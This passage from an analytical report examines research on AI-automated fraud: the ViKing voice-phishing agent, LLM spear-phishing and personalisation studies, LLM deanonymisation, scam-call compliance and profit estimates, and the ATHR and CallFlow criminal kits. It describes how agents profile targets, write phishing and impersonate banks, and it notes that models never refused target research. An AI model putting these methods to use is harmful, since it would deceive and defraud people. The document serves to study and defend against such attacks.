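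For comparison with ViKing, the researchers hired a professional ethical hacker, who tests security by attacking it with permission. The hacker got the Social Security number from 10 of 20 more people under the strongest warning, while ViKing had got it from 8 of 20. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional, but the samples are too small to establish that. The results are consistent with anything from a human advantage of about 40 percentage points to a ViKing advantage of about 20.

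### The price of a secret

A dishonest call cost $0.39 on average, and speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that. The researchers paid an average of $0.59 per call across all 720 calls, honest and dishonest, partly because some services charge a regular fee regardless of use.

Dividing $0.39 by the disclosure rate gives the cost of one secret, which was $0.50 in the first group and $1.16 in the fourth. The paper's conclusion gives a slightly lower range, $0.38 to $1.13. Both ranges leave out the cost of unanswered calls, because the researchers excluded participants who let a call go to an answering machine.

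Figueiredo and colleagues argue that awareness makes the attack less viable because it can more than double the attacker's cost. That is true only if the secret is worth very little. A fraudster who can use a working company password would hardly give up because it cost $1.16 instead of $0.50.

Prices have since fallen. ViKing's speech and language services cost about $0.35 for a 109-second call. At GPT-Live-1's price, the voice layer for a call of that length would cost about $0.09, not including phone charges or any background model.

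### What newer speech models change

ViKing ran on commercial models dating from around the start of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants who suspected an AI most often mentioned unnatural speech, a lack of emotion and slow replies. In a quarter of calls, ViKing took more than 2.1 seconds on average to respond. It also treated a pause as its turn to speak, so it interrupted people who were looking something up or spelling out a password. Password calls with this problem failed significantly more often, so the password results may understate what a better system would have obtained.

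Full-duplex models, which listen while they speak, address both the delays and the interruptions. Synthetic voices have improved too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who listened to clips of scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, though they were often confident. They tended to mistake AI voices for human when they heard hesitations and breathing sounds, and human voices for AI when the recordings were flat or overly clean. Unlike ViKing's participants, they could not question the caller.

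A better voice alone might not raise disclosure much. Participants who found ViKing's voice realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed the secret, but the correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of the 116 failed calls, 109 failed because the person refused or put the caller off. The researchers had also set ViKing not to press people for long, because an earlier version had kept insisting, which made calls long and expensive. A newer agent would therefore gain most from persuading reluctant people, but the experiment cannot show how many it would persuade.

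## Automated target research and phishing emails

ViKing's operator had to supply a profile of each target. Writing one by hand is slow because somebody has to find the right person online, read several pages about them and pick out the useful facts. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, criminals have therefore mostly saved spear phishing (phishing tailored to one target) for people such as finance directors and system administrators.

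Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether language models could take over both researching targets and writing phishing emails. They presented the experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and gave more detail in a journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

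The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Nobody told them that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks.

### How the tool researched people

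An agent running on GPT-4o researched the half of the participants who would get AI-written emails. It searched Google and read the results in a text-only browser, usually stopping after two to five sources, such as a personal website, a workplace page or a social media account. It then wrote a profile of each person's interests, work and colleagues.

The researchers rated 88% of the 51 profiles (about 45) as correct and sufficient. Another 8% (about 4) described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% (about 2) described somebody else.

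A criminal might not do as well, because the agent had each person's affiliation and field from the sign-up form, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. Students and researchers also probably have more about their work online than most people. But leaked records could give a criminal the same kind of information as the form.

The journal version compares the 88% with a 2023 figure of 25%, but the two measure different things. The 25% is the share of AI-written emails that needed no editing. That share is 71% for the new emails, which is still a large improvement.

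The models never refused to research a target. Heiding and colleagues suggest safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent with tools. The request is also hard to recognise as harmful, since a recruiter or journalist might ask for the same profile.

### Four kinds of email

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got a generic email, adapted from real spam, advertising a research workshop. A second group got an email the researchers wrote themselves using established advice on persuasion. It offered a place on a research project broad enough to interest anyone in the group, so everyone received the same text apart from their name.

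For the fully automated group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each person a different email based on their profile. The last group's emails came from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the email before sending it. They changed 8% of the profiles and 48% of the emails, mostly by altering a word or two.

| Email | People who clicked | Share | 95% confidence interval |
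|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The counts are those that fit the paper's percentages, and the intervals are calculated here with Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

### What 101 people can establish

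The automated emails outperformed the generic one by 42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 61. Even the low end of that range is a substantial advantage.

The comparison with the human expert is much less certain. The two click rates are almost identical, but in groups this small one person's click moves the rate by about 4 points. The results are consistent with either side having an advantage of up to about 26 points. Narrowing that range to 5 points either way would take about 770 people in each group. Heiding and colleagues write that the automated emails performed "on par" with the experts' emails, which is true of the observed rates but does not show that the two are equally good.

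The expert result also depends on a single email, and 11 of its 24 copies had a formatting error that turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of the 11 people who received those copies clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version (38%). The error may have made the link easier to notice, or the difference may be chance. Counting only the correct copies would give the AI a higher click rate than the expert, 54% to 38%, but 13 people are too few to support that conclusion.

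A human who researched each target might have done better than the shared email. In an earlier study by the same group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 69% to 79% of recipients clicked on emails that people wrote using a set of rules called the V-Triad, compared with 30% to 44% for GPT-4's emails. The two studies used different participants and emails, so these rates do not show how much the AI improved in a year, but they suggest that a human expert can exceed 54%.

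It is also unclear how much the research on each target contributed. About 40% of the people in both AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. However, the generic email not only lacked personal detail but also differed from the AI emails in its offer and writing. The experiment had no group that received AI-written emails without any research, so it could not separate these effects.

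### The 54% figure in Microsoft's report

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) states that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". The same paragraph adds that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, citing the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues. That preprint contains all three numbers, so Microsoft's figures are not independent evidence.

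The 54% click rate in Microsoft's report, and in coverage of it, comes from a single experiment in which 14 of 26 people clicked. A reader could easily take it for Microsoft's own measurement, because much of the report draws on the company's data, and Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day. Microsoft's summary of the report displays the 54% as a headline statistic near a count of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, which the company did monitor. The trade publication SC Media, in *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, then presented the click rates among the report's findings.

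Microsoft's wording also makes the result sound more general than it is. The 12% click rate for "standard attempts" comes from three people who clicked on one edited spam email about a workshop, sent to a university audience. Heiding and colleagues had expected a rate below 5%.

### From a click to a disclosure

The link in the experiment led to a survey about the study, and no page asked for a password or other secret. A click therefore shows that the recipient noticed the email and trusted it enough to open a link. In a calling campaign, this is closer to staying on the line than to disclosing anything. Heiding and colleagues say they want to measure what happens after the click in future work.

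A study at a large university did measure the next step. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes simulated phishing emails sent to about 9,000 employees over 11 months, with a system that logged whether people opened an email, clicked its link and entered login details. Lateral phishing means phishing that comes from inside the victim's own organisation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) gives the counts for two versions of an email on a timely subject:

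| Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 225 | 120 | 22 (9.8%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| Language model | 227 | 150 | 40 (17.6%) | 15 (6.6%) |

The language model's email drew nearly twice as many clicks as the human-written one, but only three more people entered data. Of those who clicked, 15 of 40 entered data in response to the language model's email (38%), compared with 12 of 22 for the human-written one (55%). The extra clicks may have come largely from people who were curious but too cautious to enter anything. With numbers this small, the difference in how many people entered data could easily be chance.

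AI authorship alone evidently does not make a phishing email persuasive. In the same study, only 2 of 228 people clicked on the human-written version of a more ordinary phishing email, and 1 of 216 clicked on the language model's version. Only one person in total entered data.

Unlike an email, a conversational agent can respond to a target's doubts. Some criminals use both in callback phishing, where they email targets a phone number and an AI agent answers the calls.

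### A test on older volunteers

In 2025, Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older Americans. According to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), the participants came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour. Each received one to three emails. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

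Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that about 11% of recipients, or about 12 people, clicked on the phishing emails. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 18%. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but about 12 people across nine emails are far too few to rank the chatbots.

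The test shows that some older people will click on an email that a chatbot wrote. It had no control group, so it cannot show whether AI-written emails did better than ordinary scam emails would have. The seniors' emails came from shared templates, the students' emails drew on individual profiles, and the two groups received different offers, so the 11% does not mean that older people are harder to fool than students.

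### A field experiment with 7,700 people

The best evidence on personalisation comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment that tested emails on 7,700 people. The system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote an email from the personal information it found. This is closer to a criminal's position than the first experiment, because the system had no sign-up form to help it identify people. The recipients were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026).

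In *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary of its study, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that personalisation increased link clicks by a factor of 2.4. BIFOLD describes the emails in the headline as "three times as effective" as generic ones, but the click figure is better for comparison with the earlier experiment.

In that experiment, the automated emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks as the generic one. This ratio is very imprecise because the control group had only three clicks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 14. The larger experiment's ratio of 2.4 is well within that range. Both experiments found that tailored emails work better, but the larger one suggests a smaller gain than the click rates of 54% and 12% do.

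### Which details help

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, examined the effect of each additional personal detail in a phishing email. They had 180 working adults in the United States rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague's name and a project they shared.

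The odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28% with each added level of personalization, roughly doubling over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. If, hypothetically, 20% of people said they would open the link in the least personal email, about 34% would say so for the most personal one. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points per level on a scale of 0 to 100.

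The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers do not predict how they would respond to emails in a real inbox. A more realistic test is difficult to run ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails built from public social media data, likewise asked people how suspicious the emails looked instead of targeting them with real attacks.

The participants' explanations are more informative than their stated intentions. Participants said an email was more believable when its details matched their role and routine, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague or when it made a request that would not normally arrive by email. An automated system that researches the wrong person may therefore do worse than one that uses no personal details.

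Participants supplied the details themselves, including the colleague and the project. A stranger can find some of these details on a public website, but many are known only inside an organisation. A conversational agent could get the rest by phoning someone who works there.

### What automation saves

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the same work by hand for four targets. Research took an average of 23 minutes and writing another 10. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than 3 minutes. The fully automated version took no human time and cost about 4 cents per email. The larger experiment cost about 3 cents per email, according to Phishing Tackle.

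The claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable is much less certain than these cost figures. It comes from a model that assumes each successful attack earns $136, an industry estimate, and that 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment. No reliable data exists on that percentage, so the researchers used the share of website visitors who become customers in legitimate marketing.

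With the $16,120 cost of developing the tool included, a criminal would need 2,832 targets to break even at the highest rate the researchers tried and 45,860 at the lowest. Full automation still came out ahead of the alternatives at every rate. The estimates leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

### Filters that read the email

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 381 emails were, and it flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails, some nearly twenty years old. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails.

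Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Finding no false alarms among 18 emails is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance. Only about 1% of all email is phishing, by the estimate the paper uses, so roughly half of the flagged emails would be legitimate.

### Names behind anonymous accounts

Posting under a pseudonym may not protect a person from this kind of research. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that links pseudonymous accounts to real identities, or to other accounts belonging to the same person. Older methods mostly needed structured data, such as lists of ratings and dates, but language models can work from ordinary posts. They summarise what the posts reveal about the writer, search for people who fit, and rank the candidates.

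The system outperformed the older methods and needed only publicly available models and services. The paper concludes that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online" and that the risk rises with every small fact a person posts.

This supports Zhan and Such's decision to withhold their chatbot conversations even with the names removed. It also makes a harvester's records more valuable. Someone who tells a chatbot their age, job title and country, but not their name, may have revealed enough for a similar system to identify them, particularly if they also mention a detail that appears in their public posts.

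AI companies will struggle to block this use of their models because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank. According to the paper, the combination will probably be hard to detect. People can protect themselves somewhat by using separate accounts for separate subjects and posting fewer identifying details, though that means giving up some of what makes online communities worthwhile.

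## A 4,100-person test of AI scam calls and what they would earn

The email experiment's 101 participants were too few to compare one AI model with another. Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger study of scam calls, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), in which they surveyed 4,100 American adults and held 12 longer interviews.

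Each participant listened to one recorded call or read its transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 37 versions, or about 110 people per version if the groups were equal. The versions covered five scams and six AI voice models, with human callers and harmless calls for comparison. The models were Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, and systems from Sesame, ElevenLabs and Play.AI.

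The survey's participants listened to a recorded scam call instead of talking to an agent. They could not question the caller and get answers, as ViKing's participants could, and the recording played to the end whatever they thought of it. The survey therefore measured what people expected they would do after hearing a whole scam call, not what an agent could get from them.

### How many people would comply

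Overall, 16.5% of participants either said they would do what the AI scam caller asked or were unsure. The researchers counted both groups as complying, so the share who said yes is lower. An unsure person might give in to a live caller who pressed them, or might hang up and phone the bank.

Compliance varied greatly by type of scam. Heiding and colleagues compare the scams by the odds of compliance, which is the number of people who complied divided by the number who did not. The percentages in the table are rough conversions based on these odds and the 36.1% compliance rate for the most successful scam.

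| Scam | Odds compared with the Mastercard scam | Approximate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | 1 | 10% |
| Gmail support | No significant difference | Similar to Mastercard |
| Donation | About 3 | 24% |
| Police call involving a grandmother | 3.1 | 25% |
| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 5.33 | 36% |

The 36.1% figure comes from about 110 listeners, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 45%. Everyone in that group heard the same recording, not their own sister's voice. A clone of a real relative could be more convincing, but a real listener might also know that their sister was safe at home. The scam combined a cloned voice, a family tie and an emergency, and the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

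The Mastercard and Gmail scams, which most resemble the bank and help-desk calls a data harvester would make, had the lowest success rate, at roughly 10%. By comparison, 52% of people gave ViKing a secret. This gap fits the earlier evidence that people guard their own data more closely than an employer's.

### Why persuasiveness mattered more than sounding human

Participants rated each caller's persuasiveness, trustworthiness, sentiment and resemblance to a human. Persuasiveness predicted compliance best, whether or not the listener thought the caller was an AI.

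Part of this result is almost circular, because someone who has just decided to do what a caller asked will naturally rate that caller as persuasive, and both answers came from the same questionnaire. The ratings were also correlated with each other, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

Two findings give better reason to think that sounding human matters less. Most of the voices already struck people as highly human-like, so making them more so could do little to change anyone's decision. The ViKing experiment also suggested that people can suspect they are talking to a machine and still do as it asks.

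The random assignment provides the strongest evidence. The Mastercard, Gmail and donation scams used the same five AI voices, but the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation scam as for the Mastercard scam. Most of that gap must come from what the caller asked for and the reason given.

The harmless calls support the same conclusion. All four ratings were lower for fraudulent content than for harmless content, whether people read transcripts or heard voices, so the request itself made people suspicious. Heiding and colleagues therefore recommend teaching the public to recognise manipulative conversation rather than synthetic speech.

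### Recognising an AI caller

Participants correctly identified about 70% of the AI voices, but they also mistook most of the human voices for AI. They correctly identified only 24% to 46% of the human voices, depending on the recording, so the 70% figure is not good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

A person who answered "AI" every time would identify every AI voice and no human one. Calculating how people would score on an equal mix of AI and human voices, where guessing gives 50%, helps separate skill from this habit. The survey's participants would score between 47% and 58%, so they had little or no ability to tell the two apart. They also had a strong inclination to say "AI".

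*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found a milder form of the same tendency among 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players heard short clips, half of them real, and judged each real or fake. The researchers compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021.

| Study | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
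| Listening game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 73% |
| Listening game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 68% |
| Scam call survey | 70.3% | 54% to 76% | 47% to 58% |

People caught nearly the same share of AI voices in all three rows, but the share of human voices they wrongly called AI varies widely. Their ability to tell AI voices from human ones therefore differs across the rows, which the first column alone does not show.

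Listeners in 2026 were probably both more sceptical than those in 2021 and worse at telling real speech from synthetic speech. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners became more sceptical but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. If listeners had only said "AI" more often, though, they would have caught more fakes in 2026, and they caught slightly fewer. The listeners may still not have changed much. The later game used newer voice systems, and some of its real recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021.

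The scam survey probably produced more false alarms than the game because many of its human callers were reading out scams. Listeners who sensed something wrong with a call may have concluded that the voice was an AI. The same tendency may have inflated the share of ViKing's participants (82%) who said they had suspected an AI early on.

People with more experience of AI were no better at recognising AI voices. The recognition rate was 54.4% among people who never used AI and 51.2% among those who used it often. For voice assistants, it was 53.9% among people who never used them and 46.1% among frequent users. All four rates are far below the overall rate of 70.3% for AI voices, and it is unlikely that occasional users did well enough to explain the gap. The lower rates may include people who read transcripts, whose accuracy was 53%. They can be used to compare groups, but not to measure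 how often people recognise an AI voice.

This kind of suspicion offers little protection because it does not distinguish AI callers from human ones. A person who mistakes a real bank employee for a machine may also ignore a genuine warning about their account.

### What one line would earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what the calls would earn. A human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Calls using the Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI models would lose money too, while those using Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour.

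The researchers estimate that a criminal would first have to spend $16,120 to build the system, based on 260 hours of work by an engineer earning $62 an hour. Heiding and colleagues gave the same hours and wage for their email tool, basing the estimate on their own work. An email tool and a phone agent are unlikely to take the same time to build, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

The researchers then calculated how many days of continuous calling would recover that cost. Dividing $16,120 by the total hours in those days, at 24 hours per day, reproduces the hourly profits, so the estimates assume a single phone line in use day and night.

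| Voice model | Implied profit per hour | Days to recover the cost, one line | Days, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 | 2.8 |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 | 6.6 |

Few people welcome a call from their bank at night. If the line ran for eight hours a day instead of around the clock, each break-even time would triple, to more than five years for a criminal using Sesame.

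However, a criminal who had built such a system would probably run it on many lines at once. A hundred lines would recover the cost a hundred times as fast, so even at eight hours a day the criminal would break even in one to three weeks, provided the extra calls were as successful as the first ones and phone companies didn't block them. At that scale, the cost of building the system matters much less than the profit on each line, because running a hundred lines would also multiply any loss.

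### If fewer people comply

A line makes money if its revenue exceeds its running cost, and both numbers are uncertain. The human caller's loss allows a rough estimate of revenue. In the email study, Heiding and colleagues valued an American's time at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage. If they used the same wage for phone calls, a caller who loses $27 an hour brings in about $7.50 an hour.

If an AI line brings in the same $7.50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, it makes $2.50 an hour, which is within the researchers' range. The next table shows how that profit changes as compliance falls and everything else stays the same. The last column uses a running cost of $3 an hour, the price of GPT-Live-1's voice layer alone.

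| Compliance | Revenue per hour | Profit at $5 running cost | Profit at $3 running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | $7.50 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 11% | $5.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 5.5% | $2.50 | −$2.50 | −$0.50 |

If compliance falls by a third, the profit at the higher running cost disappears. If it falls to 5.5%, a hundred lines lose $250 an hour, and adding lines increases the loss.

A fall of that size is quite possible, because some of the 16.5% were only unsure and everyone in the survey had agreed to take part. On a real call, many people hang up before hearing any request. Leybzon and colleagues saw this even among members of a survey panel.

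The success rate in the bottom row matches that of a real sales campaign. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) analyses 11,627 calls by salespeople at a large European telecommunications firm, of which 5.5% ended in a sale. The failed calls averaged 169 seconds and took up 82% of the calling time. Someone running an AI caller and paying for speech by the minute would have to pay for failed calls too. Lawful sales are only a loose guide to fraud, since a salesperson offers something real and a scammer can invent an emergency.

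Polling suggests that the success rate per attempt is far lower still. According to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17% of American adults say they have lost money to a scam, and a quarter say they have had personal information stolen in one. Someone who received one attempt a day and complied with 16.5% of them would fall for about 60 a year. Most of these attempts are texts, emails or advertisements that people can ignore, so the poll does not contradict the survey.

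### The assumed gains

The profit estimates depend just as much on the size of each victim's loss. If each success brings in $136, as Heiding and colleagues assumed for email, revenue of $7.50 an hour means one payment about every 18 hours.

Payments vary widely around an average like that. A caller who claims that a sister needs bail money can ask for far more than one who wants a donation. If each victim paid three times as much, a line with 5.5% compliance would earn as much as the original estimate. The claim that AI calls are already profitable is plausible but unproven, because there are no reliable figures for payments or real compliance.

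The estimates also leave out the value of personal data because they count only what each victim pays. A call that yields a mother's maiden name but no money counts as a failure, even if someone uses the name to open a bank account a month later. The estimates may be too low for callers who can sell or use the data they collect.

### Compared with cheap human callers

The finding that human callers lose money holds only if they are paid an American wage. The email study treated the wage as what a fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job. A "loss" in this sense means that the fraud pays less than honest work would, even if it brings in more than it costs.

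In low-wage countries, however, human callers are more profitable than AI. A caller who brings in $7.50 an hour and costs $2 leaves a profit of $5.50, nearly twice that of the best AI model in the survey. Heiding wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, though this should change in the coming years. Scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues much the same.

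The email study found the opposite for phishing emails, where AI was more profitable than human experts even at a global average wage of $2.25 an hour. The results differ because an email costs a few cents to send, however long the recipient spends reading it, while a phone agent uses paid speech services for as long as the call lasts.

Falling prices are closing this gap. In the example above, a line that costs $3 an hour makes $4.50, close to the low-wage caller's $5.50. A criminal can also add a hundred lines for one busy week and drop them afterwards, and that flexibility could matter more than the remaining dollar an hour.

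### Is AI more persuasive than people?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of today's AI scam calls is the economics of automation, not new or "superhuman" persuasion, though they do not rule out such persuasion in future systems. Their survey had little chance of detecting it because it used recordings, which cannot find out what worries a listener and respond to it. The best AI voices, particularly Sesame's, received ratings similar to those of human callers, but these ratings reflect how the voices sounded more than how well they could argue.

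Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested live persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, a total of 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI or a human without being told which. The first three experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's views on British political issues, on a scale of 0 to 100. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It led by 4.6 points over a group of 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

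In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This seems to contradict the claim that cost is the main danger, but the AI's advantage may not carry over to a phone call. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over debaters who had since practised with it and studied its replies fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way.

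A phone caller, human or AI, has to talk at a speed the listener can follow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few people would listen to a stranger that long without interrupting. People also speak much faster than they type, so a human caller would lose less time than the debaters did. These two differences remove most of the AI's advantage in volume.

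The researchers suggest that the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely tracked how persuasive it was. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the debaters made four or five, judging by the paper's figures for their improvement.

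Another result is more worrying for scam calls, since a fraudster doesn't need to be accurate. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

There is little direct evidence from spoken conversations. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people debated an AI aloud. The debates changed their views more than a control conversation did, but participants could also read a transcript as they talked, and the experiment did not compare the AI with a human persuader.

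Debt collection is closer to a scam call, because the caller wants money that the other person is reluctant to pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had missed loan payments and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Even when humans took over from the AI after six days, borrowers had still repaid slightly less a year later than those whom humans called from the start. The paper dates from March 2025 and followed borrowers for a year, so some of the calls must predate the newer speech models.

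*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a better result for AI in two field experiments with a loan-collection firm. AI agents outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the agents did not disclose that they were AI and displayed an emotion that suited the situation. In both studies the borrowers owed the money, so the callers had a legitimate reason to call, which a scammer has to fake.

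For phone calls, Heiding and colleagues are probably right that cost matters more than superior persuasion, provided that AI becomes cheaper than the low-paid workers who make such calls now. Their conclusion is harder to apply to chat agents, which can send long messages instantly and have beaten skilled humans in large experiments. The donation result suggests that a criminal could profit more from a chat agent than from a trafficked worker even if the agent cost more to run, because it could bring in three times as much per conversation.

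## Two criminal kits with AI callers: ATHR and CallFlow

Heiding and colleagues estimated what a criminal would spend to build a phone agent. By 2026, criminals could also buy or rent one. That year, two security companies described phishing kits with AI callers: ATHR, whose agents answer calls from victims, and CallFlow, whose agents call the victims. Both companies examined the software closely, but neither published figures on how many people an AI caller had deceived.

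### ATHR

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR as a complete kit for callback phishing. The operator emails people a fake security alert that seems to come from a company such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with a phone number and no link. When somebody calls the number, ATHR connects them to a human or an AI agent. The agent claims there has been suspicious activity on the caller's account, pretends to start a recovery process and tries to get a six-digit verification code.

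The kit also includes fake login pages that imitate Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL and the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase, Binance, Gemini and Crypto.com. The pages record the email address and password a victim enters, and the operator can switch the victim to a different page to match the conversation. A password and a fresh one-time code may be enough to get into an account at once, so ATHR is mainly a tool for immediate theft. It also keeps a recording and transcript of each call, including anything else the victim mentions.

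ATHR automates the conversation but not the whole crime. The operator still chooses which company to impersonate, sends the emails and rewrites them if too few people call. Someone also has to use the stolen login, and Abnormal doesn't say that the kit automates that step. The kit has a separate workspace for human callers, so its maker apparently expects some customers to keep using them.

Callback phishing suits an AI agent because the operator pays for AI speech only when a worried target calls. Callers also expect questions, since a real support line would ask them to verify their identity.

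ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10% of the criminal's profits, compared with the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues estimated for building a system. If running costs were the same, a single ElevenLabs line running day and night would recover the upfront cost in about 62 days with ATHR, compared with 226 days for a system built from scratch. Buying would be cheaper than building until total profits reached about $121,000, when the seller's share would equal the upfront saving.

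### What ATHR's dashboard shows

Abnormal's only evidence of scale is a screenshot of the kit's dashboard, which showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. Abnormal does not define an interaction, which could be a phone call, a visit to a fake page or a test by the seller. It also does not explain how it got access to the kit, or whether the dashboard belonged to a real campaign or a demonstration for buyers. Even if all 243 were calls from real victims, the number who disclosed a code would still be unknown.

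Abnormal bases its broader conclusions on the kit's design. It says one person can run campaigns against several brands without hiring callers, which is a reasonable reading of what the software does. It also expects such attacks to become more frequent. Abnormal sells email security and ends its account by recommending the kind of detection it sells, which is a reason for caution about that forecast but not for doubting that the kit exists.

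Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* covers the same kit but relies on Abnormal's research, so it is not independent confirmation.

Criminals were offering AI calls before ATHR. In September 2023 the security company Group-IB uncovered a Spanish-speaking group that offered AI voice calls alongside phishing kits imitating 36 Spanish banks. ATHR mostly adds convenience by combining the emails, phone system, AI agent and fake pages in one product.

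### CallFlow and the Balonx phishing service

Group-IB found CallFlow while investigating Balonx Sistema, a phishing service aimed at customers of more than 20 financial institutions in Mexico. Criminals rent Balonx by the week, for 3,000 pesos (about $170) as an individual or 6,000 as an office with up to eight additional accounts.

Balonx's main product is a set of fake bank pages that the operator controls while the victim is using them. The operator can choose from 14 screens that together collect passwords, one-time codes, card numbers, PINs, account balances and photographs of the victim's face and identity document. One screen urges the victim to install a supposed security app, which gives the criminals control of the victim's Android phone.

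CallFlow is a separate module whose AI agent phones people, posing as a bank representative named Carolina. Like ViKing, it links commercial speech and language services. Its suppliers, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, could cut it off if they detected it.

Group-IB does not list what Carolina asks for. The agent may be after the same passwords and codes as the fake pages, or it may only persuade people to visit those pages. The second possibility fits the software's design, since managers' accounts include contact numbers that, according to Group-IB, help coordinate the calls with the web phishing. Other criminals also combine the two. The security company Elastic describes a different operation against Mexican bank customers in which the operator locks the victim's screen behind a fake bank warning and pushes them towards live phone contact.

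CallFlow's operators still have to supply phone numbers and set up a campaign for each bank. Managers can secretly listen to live calls. Group-IB does not say how often they do so or whether a human can take over from the agent.

The evidence for CallFlow is stronger than a sales demonstration. Group-IB found its login page and then a leaked code repository. Inside the control panel, it saw campaigns for several banks and a list of phone numbers connected with one of them, so somebody had prepared to call real customers. However, Group-IB calls CallFlow "an active development project", and these findings don't show that anyone ran the campaigns.

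### How much CallFlow was used

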